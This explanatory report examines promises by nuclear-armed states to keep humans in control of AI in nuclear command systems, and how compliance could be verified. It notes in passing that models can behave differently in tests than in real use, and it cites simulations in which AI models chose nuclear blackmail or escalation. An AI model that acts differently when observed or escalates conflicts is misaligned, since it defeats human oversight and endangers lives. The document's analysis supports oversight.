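# Verifying the use of AI in nuclear command and control while protecting national technology

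## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI, and does anyone check?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Since 2022, several of them have declared that humans, not artificial intelligence, will decide on nuclear use. No agreement lets any of them check whether another is keeping this promise.

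### How a nuclear order travels, and where AI comes in

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars track the missile once it rises over the horizon. Warning software merges these signals and classifies them as an attack, a test launch or a fault. Decision-support software then summarises warnings, proposes options or predicts outcomes for the people around the leader. The leader or another authorised person decides whether to fire. If they decide to fire, an order system authenticates the command and transmits it to a launcher, which may be a silo, submarine, truck or aircraft. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes far less, so the person who decides may have only a few minutes.

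On 26 September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused a Soviet early warning satellite system to report five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction. False alarms like this are the main argument for keeping a human in the loop, which here means that a person must decide to use nuclear weapons before the system can act on that decision.

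Automation in NC3 is much older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which did not learn from data. According to former Soviet officers, it could pass launch orders to the whole arsenal after an attack had killed the leadership, with a small crew in a bunker making the final decision. A state could therefore automate much of its launch sequence without using AI, or use AI extensively in its command system while leaving the final decision to a person.

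It is hard to tell how much AI these systems contain today, because much of the public evidence is officials describing their plans. The United States has been the most open. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, told an intelligence conference that his command was looking at AI to help modernise NC3 and process data faster. He said the decision had to stay with a human. The use of AI in intelligence analysis is further along. The Pentagon has run image-recognition software on surveillance footage since it started Project Maven in 2017. It built Maven for conventional war, but searching for mobile missile launchers is much the same task.

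Observers of the field make broader claims. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said AI is moving into areas including early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, as ETV Bharat reported in *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). He added that it was difficult to tell at which point people lose control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) also describes the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. Both sources are credible on the general trend, but neither establishes that a particular model runs in a particular warning centre.

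The public record on planning and cybersecurity is even thinner. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, published by Pravda.Ru, lists American uses of neural networks to defend nuclear facilities against cyberattack, manage the security of the arsenal, model conflicts and plan logistics. The list is plausible, but it comes from a weak outlet and names no programmes. Software that routes messages around jammed or destroyed links would have an obvious use in communications, but it is best to treat this as a plan until a government documents it in a nuclear network.

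No public evidence shows that any state has built an AI that orders a nuclear launch by itself. Pravda.Ru cites research from King's College London in which AI models turned to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. That result describes how models behave in a game and is not evidence of what any military has installed, though simulations are sometimes taken as a sign of where military AI is heading.

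Most expert concern is about the steps before a launch decision. Many experts, including former military officers, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that inform leaders and lead to a hasty or misguided launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. People also tend to accept a machine's answer, a tendency called automation bias, so software can in effect make the decision even when a person is formally in charge. It therefore matters how far the wording of a promise of human control covers those earlier steps.

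### The promises, from 2022 to 2026

In the summer of 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1970 treaty that limits who may have nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The promise is broad, since "informing" covers warning software and decision support, and "executing" covers the system that carries orders. It has little legal weight, because a working paper is a submission by the governments that sign it, and the conference ended without an agreed final document after Russia blocked consensus.

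China joined the United States in a statement on the subject on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement by two leaders, who signed no treaty. It is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers only the decision, not what comes before or after it. Suppose that software classifies an alarm as an attack, ranks three responses and recommends one, and a president approves it four minutes later. This would be compatible with the Lima statement, but it is debatable whether a human also controlled everything critical to informing the decision, as the 2022 paper requires.

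A month later, the US Congress included a related statement of policy in its annual defence act, which says that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In October 2025 the United States restated its commitment to human control. Congress can question American officers about these national positions, but foreign governments cannot.

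The UN General Assembly first tried to address AI in NC3 that same autumn, on a proposal from Mexico. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), is not legally binding, even though its first numbered paragraph begins with "demands", because Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations under the UN Charter.

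The Assembly makes three main points. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are gone. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they carry them out. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce mistrust, such as declarations, notifications or hotlines. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five that tested a device before 1967, so on that reading the request for published policies does not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

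The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons. The other three are Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Part in the earlier statements described here |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | 2022 paper, 2024 statement, 2025 restatement |
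| United Kingdom | Against | 2022 paper |
| France | Against | 2022 paper |
| Russia | Against | None |
| North Korea | Against | None |
| Israel | Against | None |
| China | Not against | 2024 statement |
| India | Not against | None |
| Pakistan | Not against | None |

In the table, "not against" could mean a yes, an abstention or an absence. Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, which would rule out a yes from China, India and Pakistan, but the official roll call would settle that. All three states that issued the 2022 paper voted against the resolution, reportedly because they found its wording vague and feared limits on military development, even though its central demand resembles their own promise. A vote against 80/23 is therefore poor evidence that a government wants machines to decide, and may be better evidence that it wants others to have little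 say in the matter.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he told Donald Trump that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese readout described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The two presidents agreed to set up a safety channel for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and American and Chinese experts also put forward proposals that month. On 19 October India told the First Committee that it supports the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026). India thus became the second nuclear-armed state outside the Western group of 2022 to make a public statement about nuclear use, and the third to be at least loosely involved in the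 discussion, if one counts Russia's presence in the talks that followed.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Most of what the public knows about their understanding on military AI comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that "SI" makes ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

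Bessent's version covers every major military operation, not only those involving nuclear weapons, but its requirement is weaker. A human who is "involved" might do no more than confirm what a machine proposes, whereas the Lima statement referred to human control. Nobody has defined "major". Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that Reuters carried, so his wording covers a nuclear strike only because it would obviously be a major action. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the governments did not put the agreement into any written statement after the talks. Neither has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

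China's account is different again. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This was a proposal, and it covered AI in general without mentioning military operations or nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI in the Chinese readout. The two versions do not contradict each other, but they share only the general idea of human control. The older Lima sentence remains the two countries' more exact joint commitment on nuclear weapons.

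Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without a clear definition of which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also conceded that the field still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or escalate a war.

Later that day, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a "Declaration towards Peace". They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed at their 1985 Geneva summit and that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states repeated in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from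 unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply. Trump talked about shrinking arsenals, but the leaders set no numerical target, according to Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026).

Press accounts differ on whether the declaration covered AI. Gulf News, in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reports a pledge to cooperate more closely on AI, trade and regional conflicts, while The Korea Times and Open Magazine do not list a pledge on AI. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, had reported that the three governments were discussing a pledge of human control over nuclear use. If those talks took place, none of these accounts of the declaration reports their result. Such a pledge would have brought in Russia, which had no part in the Lima statement or the 2022 paper.

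On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for keeping these weapons under human control at the end of a conference in New York. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). Resolution 80/23 had put the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026, but the press does not seem to have reported a follow-up text or vote by early December.

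### What it would take to check

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an international commitment. (In computer science, the word can also mean formal verification, which is proving that a program meets its specification.) Arms control has relied on two main sources of evidence. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility or system under agreed rules. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception.

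None of the commitments made since 2022 provides for verification. Governments have not agreed on which systems to declare, who could examine them, or which body would consider a complaint. Resolution 80/23 comes closest. It asks states to voluntarily inform "relevant forums" about their policies and how they implement them, but "without prejudice to national security". It mentions "verification" only once, in a passage on how AI might help to verify nuclear disarmament. The AI safety channel and the promised three-way dialogue are confidence-building measures at most. In 2026 UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, ETV Bharat reported, but its new forum is for discussion and its planned guidelines for industry are voluntary. The fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out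 would be worth having for safety, but each country would review its own systems and its rivals would have to take the findings on trust.

The usual standard for verification comes from Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, who described it to the US Senate in 1988 during the debate on a treaty that banned a class of missiles. He considered verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Verification can therefore miss small violations and still be effective. How good it needs to be depends on how much a violation would matter and how long it would take to become dangerous.

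Missile build-ups are easier to detect than changes to software. A state that wants a real advantage in missiles has to build many of them, which takes factories, test flights and years, and satellites can see much of this work. With software, what a program does matters more than how many copies exist, and a single copy that can authenticate and send a launch order without a person would be significant. Installing it may take no longer than an ordinary update, and the command post would look the same in satellite images before and after. Responding to a discovery is also difficult, because a government that found the other side had automated launch might be tempted to automate its own.

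Militaries, however, change nuclear command systems slowly and test them at length. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear communications systems until 2019. The warning time that Nitze's test requires could therefore be months or years for a major change to an order system and much shorter for a new model in an analyst's software, but in either case someone would have to be in a position to notice the change.

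Inspections of nuclear forces, meanwhile, have declined. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, with no agreed successor that includes China, as Gulf News notes. Its expiry ended the last treaty right either country had to inspect the other's nuclear forces. Inspectors counted missiles, bombers and warheads but had no mandate to examine command software, so even a revived New START would leave the promises about AI unchecked. The two countries can still monitor each other by satellite, but the treaty's ban on interfering with that monitoring has also lapsed.

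## Which claims about human control of nuclear weapons can be checked?

The claim that "a human is in the loop" is harder to check than the number of missiles, which New START inspectors could count because each missile is one object in one place. The claim does not refer to a physical object, and governments do not agree on what it means. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found no shared understanding of human control, "human in the loop", or "human on the loop", in which a machine acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the loop clearly includes the decision to launch, but may or may not include assessing early warnings and recommending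 targets.

An inspector needs claims about particular machines and people that can be true or false. The promise of human control contains at least five such claims, and they require very different evidence.

### A command system in six parts

Suppose that a fictional state runs a nuclear command system with six parts:

1. The sensors are infrared satellites and ground radars, which report heat and moving objects.
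2. The warning software merges these reports into tracks. It includes a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data instead of written rules. The network estimates how likely each track is to be a missile.
3. Decision support is a language model of the kind behind commercial chatbots. It condenses warnings and intelligence reports into a one-page summary and lists three possible responses.
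4. The human authority is the country's leader, who reads the summary and talks to advisers. To order a strike, the leader types in a secret code.
5. The order system is an ordinary program on its own computer. It checks the code, then authenticates and sends the order.
6. The launcher is a missile in a silo, with equipment that fires it only on a correctly authenticated order.

The AI is in parts 2 and 3 because that is where militaries are working on it. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data.

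Lin writes that in every known system, the leader's decision passes down a human chain of command, which is supposed to deliver a valid order and stop an invalid one. The example has a shorter chain, so it is a harder case than most real systems.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No AI can send an order to the launcher | Wiring and network plans, confirmed on site, with no path from an AI to the order system or launcher | One working path, such as a maintenance port or a forgotten test account |
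| (b) No order leaves without a human authorisation | Proof and tests that the order system sends nothing without a valid code, and evidence that only people hold codes | An order sent without a code, or a machine that stores one |
| (c) AI works in warning and decision support only in declared roles | A list of models and tasks that matches the computers, activity logs, contracts and staff interviews | An undeclared model, or a declared model doing an undeclared task |
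| (d) The installed software is the declared software | Installed files identical to reference copies | One file that differs without a notified update |
| (e) The human exercises real judgment | Enough time, independent information, and exercises in which leaders catch bad advice | Routine approval, even of planted errors, or no information except the AI's summary |

The first four claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. For example, an inspector can refute claim (a) by finding one cable between the language model and the order system, but finding none doesn't rule out a connection in rooms the inspector wasn't shown.

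Claim (a) is the easiest to inspect if the designers planned for it. In the example system, the leader reads the summary on one machine and types the code into another. If no cable or radio link connects the two machines, information can pass between them only through a person, and inspectors can confirm the gap without examining any software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A physical gap is the simplest firebreak and probably the easiest to show to foreign inspectors.

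However, claim (a) covers only AI. A simple timer that launches weapons when sensors detect explosions and headquarters stops answering would comply with it. Claim (b) rules out this timer, because no person would have authorised the order.

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, is a harder case for claim (b). According to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Perimeter reportedly uses a network of sensors to detect whether a nuclear attack has occurred, then waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011. If that description is right, claim (b) is literally true because a human still authorises the launch, but a machine determines who that human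 is. An agreement would have to specify who may authorise a launch and how their authority passes on when they die.

Claim (b) also depends on where the code is kept, because the order system can verify that it received the correct code but not that a person entered it.

Claim (c) is hard to check because it is unclear where inspectors should stop looking. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Many other sensors, networks and platforms feed into them or could. An analyst might use a chatbot to draft a report on Russian submarines, and another might copy a paragraph from it into a briefing for the president, with no mention of the chatbot. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments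 that support nuclear options. Inspectors checking claim (c) would need the same disclosure from a rival.

Checking a claim about AI in NC3 also requires a clear definition of NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. A year later, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described the Pentagon as making progress on incorporating AI into NC3 cybersecurity. The two statements conflict only if software that protects an NC3 network counts as part of NC3. A declaration of AI roles would have to settle such questions in advance.

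A ban on all AI in NC3 would be simpler to inspect, since any AI found there would be a violation, but the Americans who worked on the policy did not want one. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning and detection. He wanted to restrict only AI's role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable military judgment, but it makes inspection harder, because inspectors have to find out what each model does as well as whether it is there.

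Inspectors can check claim (d) without understanding the software. They compare the installed files with reference copies, or with short fingerprints of them called hashes, and any difference counts against the host. A match does not show that the software is safe, since a program that launches missiles by itself would also match its own reference copy. But the other claims depend on claim (d). If experts prove that an order system never sends an order without a code, their proof applies to the command post only if the same program runs there.

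### Why inspecting the code cannot establish real judgment

Claim (e) is about a person. The complete source code of the example system would show that the leader has to type a code, but not whether the leader will think before typing it.

Lin describes a command chain that is automated from the satellites and radars through to a high-confidence recommendation. The national leader still decides, but has only the information the AI supplies, and so has no basis for disagreeing with it.

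Automation bias also affects people who have other information. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about four in ten of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed almost none of them. Trained soldiers have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether that was right.

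Nathan Orlando, a political scientist whose article in the journal *Survival* is the subject of RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, argues that faster missiles and better radar evasion could leave leaders only three minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear warning. They could read a one-page summary in that time, but would barely have time to ask where its claims came from.

Past false alarms have come with high stated confidence. Orlando writes that on 5 October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the rising Moon. The 1983 alert that Stanislav Petrov judged to be false registered at the Soviet system's highest confidence level, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body. A figure such as "99.9%" at the top of a leader's summary gives the software's confidence level, which is of little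 help when the software is at fault.

In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, and the screens showed a full Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have called this attack real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites directly and learned that the sites had detected no missiles. They could do this because they had a source of information independent of the warning computer. Inspectors can check whether a leader has such a source, for example a telephone line to the radar crews that bypasses parts 2 and 3. This is useful evidence about claim (e), but it shows only whether the leader has the opportunity to exercise judgment.

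Exercises can provide more evidence. A state could feed false attacks into its warning software during drills and record how often leaders caught them. A leader who approved every recommendation, including the planted errors, would refute claim (e). A high rejection rate is harder to interpret. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), by Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that operators may also distrust an AI entirely and hesitate when they need to act. Leaders who reject everything are not exercising judgment either. Leaders who knew that foreigners would read the results would also have a good reason to appear careful.

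Saltini and Pan, like Shanahan, consider "human in the loop" too narrow a rule. Shanahan worries most about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Errors can pass from one AI system to the next, including systems outside NC3, and the people deciding may not know that AI has shaped their view of events. He writes that they may have no time to ask in a real crisis. Saltini and Pan argue that a rule about human involvement gives a false sense of security, because a person can follow it and still approve a launch based on hallucinated data, which is information an AI has made up.

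Saltini and Pan would replace the rule with a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, perhaps 1 in 10 million per year. They suggest using the same approach as civil nuclear power. In 1986, American regulators set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material from a reactor should happen less than once per million years of operation. To estimate whether a design meets such a target, engineers use an event tree, in which they set out the safeguards that would have to fail before an accident and multiply the chances of each failure.

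As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the example system's warning software reports a non-existent attack once every ten years, the other sensors fail to correct it one time in a hundred, and the leader then fails to catch it one time in a hundred. The risk of an accidental launch is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling through better judgment alone, the leader could miss only one in 10,000 of the false alarms that the other sensors fail to correct.

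No programme of exercises could demonstrate such a low rate for one person under extreme stress. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the leader sees the sensor data only through an AI summary, the same bad data can cause both the software and the leader to err. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. Their proposal would still be useful to a state reviewing its own designs, because designers would have to specify which safeguard is supposed to catch which error. It is less suitable for reassuring a rival, who would have to take most of the input figures on trust.

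### Why software is harder to check than a missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two were hard to tell apart from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them externally identical, while *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (Help Net Security) says only that they shared an identical first stage. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the readings differed.

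Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that arms control has always relied on physical measurements like this, which trained experts on both sides can repeat. No such measurement exists for software. A computer running a harmless maintenance program looks the same as one that can launch missiles. It may use more electricity when running a large AI model, but this shows how much it is computing and very little about the purpose.

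Software is also easy to swap. Copying a program takes minutes and leaves the original in place, so a host could install the declared version before a visit and restore another afterwards.

Even honest hosts have to change their software to repair security flaws, sometimes urgently, and a treaty that froze the code would leave nuclear systems open to attack. A commercial language model used in decision support might have several new versions a year. An inspector's finding about software holds only until the next update, so inspectors need either frequent access or a reliable record of every change.

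Neural networks are harder to inspect than conventional programs, which consist of instructions that a programmer can in principle follow from input to output. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. An inspector with a complete copy of the weights could run the model on test cases, but could not tell from the weights themselves how it would classify an unfamiliar track. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to translate weights into concepts that people understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Models can also behave differently in tests than in use, so good behaviour in front of inspectors is only weak evidence of how a model will behave in a crisis.

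### What mathematics rules out, and what it allows

If inspectors cannot rely on tests, they also cannot rely on an automatic checker to determine correctly, for every possible program, whether it could ever send a launch order without a code. A theorem published in 1953 by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice rules out such a checker. Rice proved that if a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer it correctly for every possible program.

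The launch example shows why. For any program P, someone could write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, sends a launch order without a code. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. A perfect checker for launch orders could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that in every case. These results concern computers with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, but they still have far too many possible states for anyone to check one by one.

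The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, including deliberately confusing ones, but people can still prove things about one particular program. They can also refuse any program that comes without a proof. The host then has to write software simple enough to prove correct.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program's code matches a description of how it should behave, works on small programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a kernel, which is the central program that controls what all other programs on a computer may do. A computer checked every step of the proof. The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took roughly twenty person-years. The proof assumes that the hardware works properly, and it doesn't show that the description covers everything important.

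The example system's order program could be smaller than seL4, since it only has to check a code, authenticate an order and send it. Its specification could include the rule that no order leaves unless a valid code has arrived in the previous few minutes. A proof that the program follows this rule would cover every possible input, including ones no tester would think of, and would be strong evidence for the software part of claim (b).

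Current methods cannot prove that the language model in part 3 will behave as promised. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons and a handful of numerical inputs. A language model is far larger, and nobody knows how to specify formally what it means to summarise a situation fairly. A state that wants its promise to be provable should therefore keep AI out of the order system altogether, which would also help verify claim (a).

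### How much of the promise survives Lin's objection

Lin concludes that states are unlikely to reach agreements limiting AI in nuclear weapons, because verification would remain "daunting even with highly intrusive inspections". At one point he goes further and calls any such agreement "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites cannot see into the buildings where people develop AI. Inspectors inside cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they view the code actually running on it, and a determined adversary could fairly easily disguise that code's purpose.

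Much of Lin's argument concerns AI that would help a state destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike, for example by finding submarines. Any large data centre could run such software, so inspectors would have to search a whole country. Lin extends his conclusion to limits on AI in command and control, but there, how much of a country inspectors would have to search depends on which of the five claims they are checking.

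His objection is strongest against claim (c). Inspectors would have to show that no undeclared AI influences warning or decision support anywhere in a network whose full extent even its owner may not know. A host could describe a model that recommends targets as one that summarises maintenance reports, and inspectors could not disprove this by examining the model's weights. They might still learn of a violation from a leaked document or a contractor, but an inspection that found no violation would be weak evidence of compliance.

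Claim (d) holds up better because disguising a program's purpose does not help a host when inspectors only compare files. The disguised program either matches the reference copy or differs from it. Lin is right that inspectors need to know what is actually running, and a compromised computer could show them the declared files while running others. This is a hard engineering problem, but it concerns identified machines, and inspectors could bring their own equipment or remove a randomly chosen storage drive to examine it.

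The disguise argument is weaker still against a proven order system. Lin assumes that inspectors must understand whatever code the host has written. If the agreement requires a small program with a proof that a computer can check, code too confusing for such a proof fails the inspection, whatever its real purpose. Inspectors may also need to see only the order system and the launcher, which are a small part of the whole system and contain no AI in the example.

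Lin's objection about hidden code hardly matters for claim (e). Inspectors could have all the code and an honest host and still not know whether a leader with three minutes to decide would question the summary.

Claims (a) and (b) are therefore the best candidates for inspection, but one version of Lin's objection still applies to them. Anyone who has a launch code can copy it, so the state could keep a second copy in an automated system that inspectors never visit. The order system that they do visit would still pass every test. Inspectors would have stronger evidence if launching a missile also required a physical act at the silo, such as two officers turning switches that complete a circuit. They can examine a switch and trace the wires behind it if the host lets them into the silo.

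## Why do governments refuse foreign inspection of weapons software?

A government that keeps all its promises about AI can still have military reasons to refuse foreign inspection, because the evidence of its compliance is mixed with information an attacker would want. Inspectors have to enter a missile silo to trace the wires behind a launch switch, and they may have to enter a command post to check an order system.

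### How an inspection could help an attacker

Suppose the fictional state lets a rival's experts examine the code, activity logs and rooms of its six-part command system. The visit could weaken the state even though it has no forbidden AI to hide.

Large programs almost always contain errors, some of which let an outsider crash the program or feed it false data. An expert who reads the code to look for a hidden launch function will see these errors too, and does not have to report them. The neural network in the warning software has weaknesses of a different kind. A rival with a copy of its weights could calculate which small changes to a missile's heat signature would make the network least likely to recognise it. Otherwise, the rival would have to guess, and could not test its guesses on the real network.

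The rival could learn the host's response times from the logs. Suppose the host needs eleven minutes to go from first detection to a transmitted order, while a missile from a submarine off its coast arrives in eight. The rival may already have suspected this, but the logs would confirm it, and the rival could use the delay to plan an attack.

Inspectors would also learn the fallback procedures: who takes over if the leader dies, which radio link replaces a broken cable, and how long a crew waits before it assumes that headquarters has been destroyed. A rival that knows these things can attack the main system and its backup together. The software contains some of this information, because the system that handles orders needs rules for whose codes to accept and when.

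Anyone who visits a hidden command post learns where it is. A host can repair a software error in days and change a procedure in months, but building a new bunker takes years.

Finally, an inspection can remove uncertainty that helps a state deter attacks. Doubt about escaping retaliation can be enough to deter an attacker. Every British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in safes on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office, so an attacker has to allow for an order to retaliate even if the letters contain none. If inspectors established what a command system does after the leader's death, they would remove that doubt and weaken deterrence for any state whose arrangements are weaker than its rivals fear.

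In 1932, the British Admiralty opposed inspections of armaments partly because some stocks of war material had sunk to "a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Coe and Vaynman use this episode in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) to support a general theory of why states refuse inspectors.

### The trade-off as an inequality

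Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet deals to avoid them are rare. The American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because a state that let inspectors go anywhere at any time would prove its compliance but also give the other side a military advantage. They call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why deals are rare, since such inspections could dispel it.

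Their model has a host, which might cheat, and an inspecting state. Let d be the chance that the inspecting state finds out if the host cheats in a given period, such as a year. The more the host opens up, the higher d is. In simplified notation, a deal with inspections is possible only if

**N ≤ S**

N, for *needed*, is the lowest value of d that makes cheating unprofitable for the host. S, for *safe*, is the highest value of d at which the inspecting state still does better by keeping the deal than by exploiting what it has learned.

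N depends on the host's temptation. If G is the host's average gain from cheating for one period, after costs, and L is what it loses if caught, then roughly

N = G / L

S is the largest value of d for which

E(d) + R ≤ V

Here E(d) is what the inspecting state could gain by breaking the deal and using what it learned from the inspections to attack or arm. R is what the host could gain by expelling the inspectors and then cheating. V is the total value the two states can share while the deal lasts. If E(d) + R exceeds V, no way of dividing the benefits gives both states a reason to stay in the deal.

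In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, if inspections reveal only whether the host complies, closer inspection doesn't give the inspecting state more to use against the host. They prove that some level of inspection then always supports a deal, however tempting cheating is. Distrust alone therefore does not prevent agreement in their model. The obstacle is that inspectors also learn other information, which the inspecting state can't credibly promise not to use.

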